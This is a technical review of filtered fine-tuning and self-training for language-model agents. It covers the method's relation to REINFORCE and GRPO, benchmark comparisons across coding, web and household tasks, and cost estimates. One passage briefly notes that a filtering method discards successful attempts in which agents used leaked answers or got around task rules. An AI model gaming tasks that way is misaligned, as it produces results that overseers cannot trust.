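Filtered fine-tuning looks like ordinary imitation, but it is closely related to reinforcement learning. Take a single task and let R(y) be 1 if trajectory y passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the check is right, the success rate is p = Σ π(y) R(y). Reinforcement learning in its simplest form, an algorithm called REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction that raises p fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, that direction is

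∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R ∇log π].

Filtered fine-tuning averages ∇log π over the kept trajectories only. An average over successes is the average of R ∇log π over all attempts, divided by the share that succeed:

E[∇log π | R = 1] = E[R ∇log π] / p = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

For a single task, filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning push the model's weights in the same direction. They differ only in how strongly they push, which matters when there are several tasks. Reinforcement learning on expected reward raises the average of p, the probability of success, while filtered fine-tuning raises the average of log p if all tasks count equally. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard task is then worth as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easier one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives a short proof of this.

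The factor 1/p can be very large, but a finite number of attempts limits it. A task with no successes contributes nothing, so the average push is pass@n times ∇log p, which is

[1 − (1 − p)^n] / p × ∇p.

As p approaches zero, the weight on ∇p approaches n. With eight attempts, even the hardest task gets at most eight times the weight it would have under expected reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this weighted gradient is the exact gradient of the sum pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@n/n. More attempts therefore change the goal of training as well as reducing the noise.

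### Pooled tasks and frozen data

In practice, developers usually pool the kept trajectories from all tasks and weight each trajectory equally, which removes the factor 1/p. A task contributes np trajectories on average, and each adds ∇p/p to the gradient, for a total of n∇p. Without a cap on trajectories per task, training therefore starts in the same direction as reinforcement learning on expected reward. A cap of one trajectory per task restores the weights in the formula above, and higher caps fall in between. The cap therefore partly determines how much weight training gives to hard tasks.

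By the same calculation, the dominance of easy tasks seems a little less serious. When an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the pushes from its successes mostly cancel, as they do for unfiltered samples, so easy tasks influence the average direction less than their 61% share of the data suggests. They still add noise and use up training time, and the model may start to memorize them after several passes.

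All of this describes the first training step, when the model being trained is still the one that wrote the samples. Fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps on the same data, and by the end the model has moved away from the one that produced it. Singh and colleagues justify this with expectation-maximization, an old statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let q be the distribution of the old agent's successes, so that q(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / p_old. For any new model π that could produce those successes,

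log p ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y) / q(y)],

and the two sides are equal when π is the old model. Sampling and filtering produce examples from q, which is the expectation step. Fine-tuning then makes those examples more probable and so raises the right-hand side, which is the maximization step. Because the two sides start out equal, log p must rise by at least as much as the right-hand side does.

This guarantee applies only to the success rate on the training tasks, and only if the model fits the whole distribution q. A real training set has only a few samples from q for each task, so a model can make those exact trajectories very probable without making other successful ones more likely. This is one way that training results can improve while test results get worse.

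Xiong and colleagues tried correcting for changes in the model during training. They weighted each token by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and limited how much a large ratio could affect an update. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.1%. Using the ratios without the limit gave worse results than plain filtered fine-tuning.

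### What group-relative methods add

The group comparison that DeepSeek-AI used to train R1 is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it has become a common alternative to filtered fine-tuning. It gives each attempt the weight

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Unlike one round of filtered fine-tuning, GRPO trains on failed attempts too, uses the group average as a baseline, and samples again from the updated model after one or a few training steps.

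Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward can reduce noise without changing the average direction of the push. The subtraction adds the term −b E[∇log π] to the average push, and this term is zero by the earlier cancellation argument. When all eight attempts succeed, filtered fine-tuning trains on all eight, and their pushes cancel only on average, whereas GRPO gives all of them a weight of zero.

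Dividing by the standard deviation does change the goal. Davis and Recht show that, with large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, which gives a task the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares each method's weight on ∇p.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | Filtered, equal say per task, 8 attempts | Filtered, equal say per task, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
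| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to tasks that the agent almost always solves and to tasks it almost never solves. It is hard to see why a developer would want extra weight on tasks the agent almost always solves. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these goals to plain expected reward. They point out that a flexible enough model would reach the optimum for all of them by succeeding on every task.

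Real training stops well short of that optimum, and the weights seem to affect the results it reaches. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation, which gives the weights of filtered fine-tuning while still using failed attempts and a baseline. In maze navigation, it did better with four attempts per maze than RLOO, which targets expected reward, did with 128. For models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, it matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. These results favor giving more weight to hard tasks, although none of the experiments involved agents that use tools over many turns.

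### Direct comparisons

Xiong and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning with several reinforcement learning methods on mathematics. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered, with the probability correction | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
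| PPO, an older and more complex method | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE, skipping all-right and all-wrong questions | 56.4% | 28.5% |

With the correction, filtered fine-tuning came within a point of GRPO on both models. It also learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations. Then its answers became less varied and its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

The bottom row suggests that much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from not training on questions where every sampled answer was wrong. Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and used no baseline, so these questions pushed the model away from everything it had written. Removing them gave the largest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. The cancellation argument may explain why removing them helps. If the model always fails a question,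 the pushes from its answers average to zero, so any particular batch contributes only noise.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to apply a series of operations to a range of integers and report a result, such as a count or median. The model solved 67.3% of the 300 test problems before training. Filtered fine-tuning used one large batch of samples from the original model. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for filtered fine-tuning on each set of training problems, and used a single standard recipe for GRPO.

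| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning, one round | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed ones that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The model trained with GRPO on the mixed training set solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% for the original model and at most 30% for models trained with any version of single-round filtered fine-tuning.

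One round of filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, with answers sampled at temperature 1.0. But rewarding the model for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. Much of what the model learned from filtering may therefore have been how to finish an answer properly. Developers can test for this by comparing a trained agent with one that has learned only the required format.

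The two studies differ mainly in how fresh the samples were. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model throughout, and training on successes alone did nearly as well as GRPO. Chaudhry sampled only once, but when the sampling for the 73 problems was divided into three rounds, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times in the same experiment, so more rounds might have closed more of it. Chaudhry also kept every distinct correct answer, which probably made filtered fine-tuning less effective, especially on hard problems. These results are good evidence for sampling often and capping the number of correct answers kept per problem, but they don't settle how much an agent gains from failed attempts.

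For agents, filtered fine-tuning can be chosen over GRPO simply because it is easier to run. GRPO needs sampling and training to run together, with updated weights going back to the sampler after each short burst of training. The system that Xue and colleagues built to supply attempts for this kind of training can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Filtered fine-tuning can finish all its sampling before training starts, even if that takes several days. *SERA* (2026), by a five-person team that trains coding agents, gives infrastructure and unstable training as reasons for choosing supervised methods. It adds that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward for models already at the frontier.

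### Learning from failed attempts

In the 1,000-task example, more than half of the attempts fail, and filtered fine-tuning discards them all. A developer can use them without full reinforcement learning by training the model to prefer a success over a failure on the same task. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of attempts, which the developer has to make before discarding the failures. NVIDIA's example code filters first, which leaves only pairs of successes with different scores. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.8% after several rounds of DPO, lower than after filtered fine-tuning.

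Yang and colleagues used a different kind of contrast in their 2024 method, A3T. Their agent attempted household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop. When it failed, they had it retry up to 40 times in ALFWorld or 20 in WebShop, and they replaced about half of its chosen actions with randomly sampled ones. GPT-3.5 then wrote a reason for each random action, so that the trajectory still read as reasoning followed by action. The researchers discarded the retries that failed and grouped the successful ones with the agent's original failure.

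In training, each success had a reward of +1 and the original failure −1. Setting the failure's reward to 0 would give ordinary filtered fine-tuning. With K successes and one failure, the total push is

Σ ∇log π(success) − ∇log π(failure)
= (1 − 1/K) Σ ∇log π(success) + (1/K) Σ [∇log π(success) − ∇log π(failure)].

The first part imitates the successes, and the second widens the gap in probability between the successes and the failure. If there is only one success, the imitation part vanishes and the model trains on the contrast alone. This can be unstable, because the model can widen the gap by making the failure much less probable without making the success more probable. Yang and colleagues therefore collected several successes per failure.

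The initial agent, trained on GPT-3.5's successes, solved 86% of 134 unfamiliar household tasks. Later rounds brought this to 94%, 96% and then 95%. In WebShop, the success rate rose from 45.4% to 49.0% after one round of contrastive training and then stopped improving. Training on the same successes without the failures gave 45.6%. The 3.4-point difference is 17 of the 500 test tasks, and on the 400 validation tasks the difference was only half a point. The evidence that the negative reward helps is therefore weak, and much of the improvement on household tasks may have come from the extra exploration, in which the agent succeeded at tasks it had failed before.

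A reward of −1 also penalizes every step of a failed attempt, including the useful ones. An agent may read the right files and reproduce the bug before making one bad edit. When Slinko and colleagues examined 20 failed software repairs by hand, they classified at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, keeps failed attempts but uses a second model, the critic, to find the harmful steps. Those steps remain in the input, but the model isn't trained to reproduce them.

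In an example from JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, an agent starts editing code before reproducing the bug, against its instructions. The critic marks this step as a mistake, so the model doesn't learn to imitate it but still learns from the steps that follow. If the agent later repairs its mistake, the model learns how to recover. Cutting the trajectory at the first mistake would remove the recovery, while deleting only the mistake would leave later steps responding to something that no longer appears.

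Slinko and colleagues tested the method on distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from SWE-smith's collection. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories, or about 13 cents each.

| Training data | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures | 27.7% |
| Failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
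| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes, and failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Adding masked failures to the successes raised the result by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. In repeated training runs on failures alone, masking improved the result by 1.1 points. Both gains are small, about the size of the average difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Slinko and colleagues did not report whether adding 5,000 more successes would have worked better than adding 5,000 masked failures, although the full collection had nearly enough successes for that comparison.

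On 444 steps that people had labeled, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Masking steps in the successful trajectories as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%, perhaps because the critic removed good steps from attempts that had already passed a more reliable check.

JetBrains Research attributes the student's rise from 7.0% to 27.7% after training on failures alone to copying a more capable model. Self-training would be a harder test because an agent that trains on its own failures has no stronger model to copy, so any benefit would have to come from the critic's labels.

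## What agents have gained from this training

Agents usually gain less from imitating their own successes than from imitating stronger models (distillation), and the gains are less dependable. These gains can still be large when the agent already succeeds fairly often. Distillation has helped agents a lot, and most published results come from it.

### Both kinds of training on the same bugs

Pan and colleagues tried both in 2024 on the bug-repair tasks described earlier. For distillation, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered 294 tasks. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Training on a quarter or half of the trajectories gave worse results, so more data would probably have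 helped further.

Some of the improvement came from getting stuck less often. The smaller model repeated the same action three times in a row on 39.6% of the tasks before training and on 21.0% afterwards.

For self-training, Pan and colleagues had the trained 32B model make six attempts at each of the 2,438 tasks. About 6% of the attempts passed, which gave 868 trajectories. They then trained the original model on these 868 together with the 491 from the stronger models. Adding the 868 lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, from 15.3% with the 491 alone to 8.7%.

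All of these results used a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) called OpenHands, which lets the model run almost any command in any order. Pan and colleagues also tried another scaffold, Moatless Tools, which makes the task shorter and easier to get right by leading the model through a fixed workflow. Without this training, the 32B model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite in Moatless and 3.0% in OpenHands.

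In Moatless, the models trained only on their own successes. They made 30 attempts at each of 230 simpler tasks, and the researchers kept at most two successes per task, preferring short ones. Over two rounds, the 7B model improved from 7.0% to 10.0%. The 32B model improved from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round, and its score did not change in the second.

The gains from self-training in Moatless were slight. Out of 300 tasks, the 7B model solved nine more and the 32B model two more, which could easily be luck. The paper presents this as an improvement and calls self-training ineffective in OpenHands, where the loss of 20 tasks is harder to attribute to chance. The 32B model in Moatless also finished without editing any code much less often (9.7% of attempts, down from 24.3%), but it solved almost no more bugs, so it seems to have learned to submit an edit but not to find the right one.

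Pan and colleagues attribute the difference between the scaffolds mainly to the shorter tasks and better starting performance in Moatless. The training data may also have mattered. In OpenHands, nearly two thirds of the final training set came from an agent that failed 94% of the time, and these trajectories were added to those from GPT-4o and Claude. Because the researchers restarted training from the original model, it learned from a mix of good and mediocre agents instead of only good ones.

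The agent's own attempts were more useful for training a judge, a second model that predicts whether a trajectory succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained one on successes and failures from both the trained agent and the stronger models. When this judge chose the best of 16 attempts at each task, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. However, this method requires 16 attempts at every task, whereas training the agent itself improves a single attempt.

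### Websites, games and household tasks

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) tested self-training without a real success check. Their agent, built on Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites such as shops, maps and forums. The researchers discarded attempts in which the model said it could not do the task or the website returned an error. This left 58 attempts, of which 25 were true successes.

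The original agent had 58 true successes and 754 failures, so this filter wrongly passed only about 4% of the failures. Most of the kept trajectories were still failures, because failures were 13 times as common as successes and the filter rejected more than half of the successes.

Training on steps from these trajectories raised the success rate from 7.1% to 8.9%. Adding examples in which the model made up both the task and the web pages raised it to 9.4%, which meant the agent completed 18 more tasks than before training. A second round of training, which used only real attempts, gave a success rate of 8.4%. The data for that round contained a higher proportion of failures.

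These gains are weak evidence for two reasons. The agent trained on attempts at the same 812 tasks the researchers tested it on, although it never saw the answers. And an agent that immediately answers "not applicable" to every task scores 4.7% on WebArena, so a low score doesn't require much skill.

In *AgentGym*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2025) obtained larger gains by starting with a more capable agent. They first trained Llama-2-Chat-7B on 6,130 trajectories collected from GPT-4-Turbo, crowd workers and rule-based solvers. This step is mostly distillation. In each of four rounds of self-training, the agent then attempted every task once, and the researchers retrained the initial agent on its successes combined with the original 6,130 trajectories. For comparison, they trained a model on 14,485 collected trajectories with no self-training.

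| Tasks | Untrained model | 6,130 collected trajectories | The same, then self-training | 14,485 collected trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.5 | 66.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 2.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 0.2 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 0.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 0.8 | 26.4 | 38.0 | 74.5 |
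| Wordle | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 1.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI and SciWorld, where they are average rewards out of 100.

In the top four rows, self-training helped more than expanding the collected data to over twice its size. But on SciWorld the additional demonstrations helped four times as much as self-training, and on Wordle self-training didn't help at all. This is roughly what one would expect, since an agent that rarely succeeds collects few successes to learn from. One odd exception is a set of movie-database tasks, where self-training took the agent from 5% to 60% while the larger collected set left it at 5%. That test had only 20 tasks, though, and the Wordle test only 25.

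AgentGym also helps to explain the failure in OpenHands. Much like Pan and colleagues, Xi and colleagues mixed the agent's own successes with the original demonstrations and restarted from an earlier model, but their agent improved, so the method isn't harmful in itself. Their agent already succeeded on well over half of the WebShop and ALFWorld tasks, which makes a low starting success rate the more likely cause of the failure in OpenHands.

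### Results from 2026

Recent distillation uses far more trajectories. For its main model, *SERA* trained Qwen3-32B on about 25,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6, a larger open model. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 32,000 trajectories from Qwen3.7-Max. To get enough tasks, they reconstructed working environments from recordings of earlier agents' attempts and had models write new tasks for those environments.

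*daVinci-Agency* (2026) is the clearest recent case of self-training on long tasks. GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories, judged them and was then trained on them. Each task follows a chain of up to five real changes to a software project, where later changes build on or correct earlier ones. The agent's own edits, including any mistakes, carry over from one stage to the next. The trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, and the main experiment used only 239 of them.

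The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Source | Training | Model | Trajectories | Test and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Distillation | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| *SERA* | Distillation | Qwen3-32B | 25,224 | SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Distillation | Qwen3.5-27B | 31,977 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, September 2026 | 46.2% | 58.1% |
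| Pan and colleagues, OpenHands | Self-training added to distillation | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 868 own, 491 others | SWE-bench Lite, 2024 | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| Pan and colleagues, Moatless | Self-training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | At most two per task | SWE-bench Lite, 2024 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | Self-training | Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat | 58, plus invented examples | WebArena, 2024 | 7.1% | 9.4% |
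| Xi and colleagues | Self-training after distillation | Llama-2-Chat-7B | Successes from four rounds | ALFWorld, 2025 | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| *daVinci-Agency* | Self-training | GLM-4.6 | 239 | SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 60.8% | 63.2% |

In one of the two large distillation runs, *SERA*'s student closed about 70% of the gap to its teacher, GLM-4.6, which scored 60.8% under the same conditions. In the other, the student closed about 40% of the gap to its teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 74.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

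In *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6's average score over six benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 47.5%. A smaller gain is unsurprising here, since GLM-4.6 had no stronger model to learn from. It improved most on SciCode, which tests scientific programming (6.2% to 15.4%), and on Toolathlon, which tests use of many different tools (15.7% to 23.1%). Its score fell slightly on a set of airline customer-service tasks.

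Differences of two or three points may be noise. *SERA* ran 78 experimental conditions with three random seeds each and measured how much the results varied. The standard deviation was typically 1.2 percentage points and sometimes as high as 3. *SERA* estimates that reliably detecting a one-point improvement takes about 15 seeds. The 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified in *daVinci-Agency* is therefore uncertain, though its gain on Toolathlon is more convincing.

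### Does it matter whether the attempts succeeded?

Two of these projects tested whether successful attempts make better training data than unsuccessful ones, and they reached what look like opposite conclusions.

*SERA* makes its data without running any tests. The teacher model receives a random function from a project and a vague instruction, such as that the function is related to a certain type of bug. It explores the code, makes some change, and then describes the change in the style of a request that a programmer might file. Finally, it starts again from the original code and tries to make the same change from the description alone.

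The check compares the lines changed in the two attempts. If P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first patch and P₂ the set in the second, the score is

r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|.

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of them, the score r is 0.6. Extra lines in the second patch don't lower it. A score of 1 counts as full verification, anything between 0 and 1 as partial ("soft") verification, and 0 as none.

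*SERA* trained models on up to 7,400 second-attempt trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, selected at different verification thresholds. The results differed by at most 2.9 points. Models trained on unverified trajectories did about as well as those trained on fully verified ones, so there was no sign that stricter checking helped. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.066), but with so few training runs, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

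In *daVinci-Agency*, the judge scored the agent's patch from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the one human programmers had used. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written feedback and could try again, up to three times. The researchers discarded attempts that still scored too low. A separate experiment with 1,181 task queries compared training with and without this filter.

| Benchmark, 2026 | GLM-4.6 before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
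|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode, main problems | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Training without the filter nearly destroyed the model's ability to repair software. Filtered training raised the average score a little, but all of the gain came from SciCode. The average on the other four benchmarks fell from 0.491 to 0.485. The experiment is strong evidence that the filter prevented damage, but much weaker evidence that training on the filtered data helped.

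The size of the fall, from 61% to 9%, is puzzling because, by the cancellation argument, a model that trains on a fair sample of its own attempts should perform roughly as well as before. The paper attributes the fall to noise in the self-generated data. Such a large fall suggests that many of the unfiltered trajectories were broken in some way, not just unsuccessful. An early mistake may have spoiled the later stages of a chain, leaving the agent to spend much of a very long trajectory struggling with its own bad code. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe the rejected trajectories.

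Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

*SERA*'s "unverified" data had already been filtered to some extent. The comparison left out every trajectory longer than 32,000 tokens, which probably removed many attempts in which the agent had got lost. Its score also measures how many lines the teacher's patch shares with its own earlier patch, which nobody had tested for correctness. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, overall line overlap tracked overall test results closely, but an individual repair can be correct and still have an overlap of zero if it is written differently. The experiment therefore shows that agreement with an earlier patch matters little, but it doesn't establish that success matters little.

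In *daVinci-Agency*, by contrast, the judge that filtered the trajectories also gave the agent feedback. The judge had access to the human solution, so its feedback could guide the agent towards that solution. Some of the kept trajectories may therefore contain information that the agent couldn't have found alone.

**Source of the trajectories.** In *SERA*, GLM-4.5-Air solved about twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as the untrained student, so its failed attempts could still teach the student something, as in the experiment by Slinko and colleagues on failed repairs. The failed attempts in *daVinci-Agency* came from the model being trained, which could already do the useful parts of them.

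Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that it matters which model wrote the training trajectories. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on about 36,000 old trajectories from public collections and another on Qwen3.7-Max's attempts at the same recovered tasks, without filtering those attempts for success. The old trajectories lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 36.7%, while the new ones raised it to 52.1%. This 15-point difference is far larger than any effect of filtering the paper reports.

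Filtering out failed attempts may help more when a larger share of attempts fail. Wu and colleagues compared training on all of Qwen3.7-Max's attempts with training on only those that passed every test. On tasks set in a single project, where 72% of attempts passed, filtering changed the score from 56.0% to 56.4%. On harder tasks that involved two projects, where 49% passed, it raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4%, even though it halved the data. Scores varied by two or three points between runs, so even the larger gain could be due to chance.

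Keeping only successful attempts can also hurt performance. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on attempts at synthetic command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 12.4% after training on all the attempts and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of more than half the data. Filtering for success also removes the hardest tasks first, which could have contributed. The smaller dataset can't be the full explanation, however, because the 83,448 successful attempts that remained were many times more than *SERA* used.

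Adding failures does not always help either, as Slinko and colleagues found when they mixed failed trajectories with successful ones. For distillation, the value of a success filter seems to depend on the student, the tasks and the quality of the failures, so it is worth testing on a small scale, ideally with equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data. For self-training, there is a good theoretical reason to filter and one dramatic example of what can happen without filtering.

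*SERA* adds that verification may become necessary later, once a model has learned all it can from unverified trajectories. An inexperienced model can learn a lot about using a command line from an attempt that fails to fix the bug, but a model that already solves most of its tasks needs to learn which repairs are right, and failed attempts are little help with that.

### Filtering on how the agent worked

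Some recent projects judge the agent's behavior as well as, or instead of, its final result. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) did this for agents that train other language models. It reported that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 30.7 after training on trajectories selected for good behavior and 26.1 after training on those selected for good outcomes.

The comparison is closer than these scores suggest. The outcome filter led to improvements in 8 of the 12 test settings and the behavior filter in 7. But the agent trained with the outcome filter completed no training runs in two settings, which probably lowered its average. Selecting for behavior may have made the agent more reliable without improving its best work.

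*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also keeps some failed attempts that show useful diagnosis and recovery. A reviewing model reads each trajectory and checks whether the agent's actions respond to what the environment returned. The method discards successful attempts in which the agent used a leaked answer or got around the rules of the task.

The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with success filters. Keeping only successful trajectories can remove many examples of failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs, which show an agent how to recover from trouble. The loss is smaller if the agent got into trouble but still succeeded, because the filter keeps the whole trajectory, including the recovery.

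Success filtering still does well in some comparisons. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained small models to run machine learning experiments. Training only on the trajectories that beat a baseline program worked better than training on all of them or on all but the weakest.

### How developers use the method

By 2026, filtered fine-tuning had two main uses. Many developers used it to copy a stronger model's behavior into a new one. Others used it between stages of reinforcement learning to transfer what a model had learned to a fresh copy.

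*Marathoner* (September 2026) describes a large example of copying. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all the tests. The developers trained their new model on all 40,820 successes, about a quarter of the roughly 159,000 attempts. The three scaffolds produced similar numbers of successes, so the new model was trained on the same kinds of work done through different tools.

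*ZGCM-1* (2026), from the same month, describes a less strict approach. Its developers collected command-line trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. They kept at most two per environment from each collection and preferred successful ones. When no success was available, they kept valid failures and labeled them as such. About 27% of the Claude trajectories and 32% of the GLM ones were failures. The labels let the developers later train on either the full set or the successes alone.

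Wu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, kept only single-request trajectories that passed every test. For longer sessions, in which a simulated user makes one request after another, they also kept failures that the agent later repaired. Nearly 70% of the 3,079 sessions contain at least one repaired failure. Adding the sessions to the single-request data improved results on a benchmark of long coding sessions. The improvement was much smaller when the simulated user had no test results to base its next request on.

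They also compared ways of doubling a set of 17,558 trajectories. Adding new environments raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second solution to each existing task raised it to only 53.9%. The differences are close to the variation between runs, but they are consistent with the argument for capping the number of trajectories per task.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) combines the method with reinforcement learning to train a model for robots and other physical agents. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each question. The developers filtered these down to about a million examples and used them to train an earlier version of the model, which then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI had used a similar sequence for R1. One filter favored questions on which the kept attempts agreed, so,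 like a majority vote, it could keep wrong answers that the attempts shared.

*UI-Voyager* (2026) also used several rounds of self-training for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. It first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by Qwen3-VL models of various sizes. In later rounds, the latest trained model produced the attempts. Each round used new tasks so that the agent wouldn't just memorize old ones.

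Xue and colleagues gave their desktop agent few attempts at tasks it solved reliably and more at harder ones. They then used a judge model to find redundant steps in the successful trajectories and excluded those steps from the training targets. The final collection had tens of thousands of trajectories.

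## What the loop costs and when it pays

The developer pays for every attempt, including the ones the filter throws away. When the agent usually fails, failed attempts account for most of the cost.

Suppose an attempt costs c on average, counting the model's tokens, the container and the success check. The agent truly succeeds with probability p, and the check accepts a share t of the true successes. This share is the check's true positive rate, which is one minus its false negative rate. A developer who pays nc for n attempts keeps npt true successes on average, so each one costs

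nc / npt = c / (p × t).

The table gives the result for attempts that cost $1.

| Success rate | Cost per success if the check accepts all of them | If it accepts 86% | If it accepts 50% | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | $5.81 | $10 | 14 |
| 2% | $50 | $58.14 | $100 | 149 |
| 0.2% | $500 | $581.40 | $1,000 | 1,497 |

The 86% is the average that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found for mathematics checkers. A check that misses half of the successes doubles the number of attempts needed for each kept trajectory, but a fall in the success rate from 20% to 0.2% multiplies it by 100. Pan and colleagues' self-training in OpenHands took about 17 attempts for each kept trajectory.

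The average cost must include failed attempts, which can cost more than successful ones because a stuck agent may keep going until it runs out of steps. If a success costs $0.50 and a failure $1.50, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time costs an average of $1.30 per attempt, or $6.50 per success. A developer who looked only at the kept trajectories would estimate $2.50 per success.

An average success rate can also hide expensive tasks. If the agent solves half of its tasks 38% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average success rate is 20% and a success costs $5 on average. But 95% of those successes come from the easier half, and each success on the harder half costs $50.

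### Long tasks

Longer tasks require more computation per success, because each attempt takes more steps and fewer attempts succeed. Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability s, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the success rate is s^H. The table shows the effect of task length when s is 95%.

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Attempts per success | Steps paid for per success |
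|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 17 |
| 25 | 28% | 3.6 | 90 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 | 650 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 169 | 16,900 |

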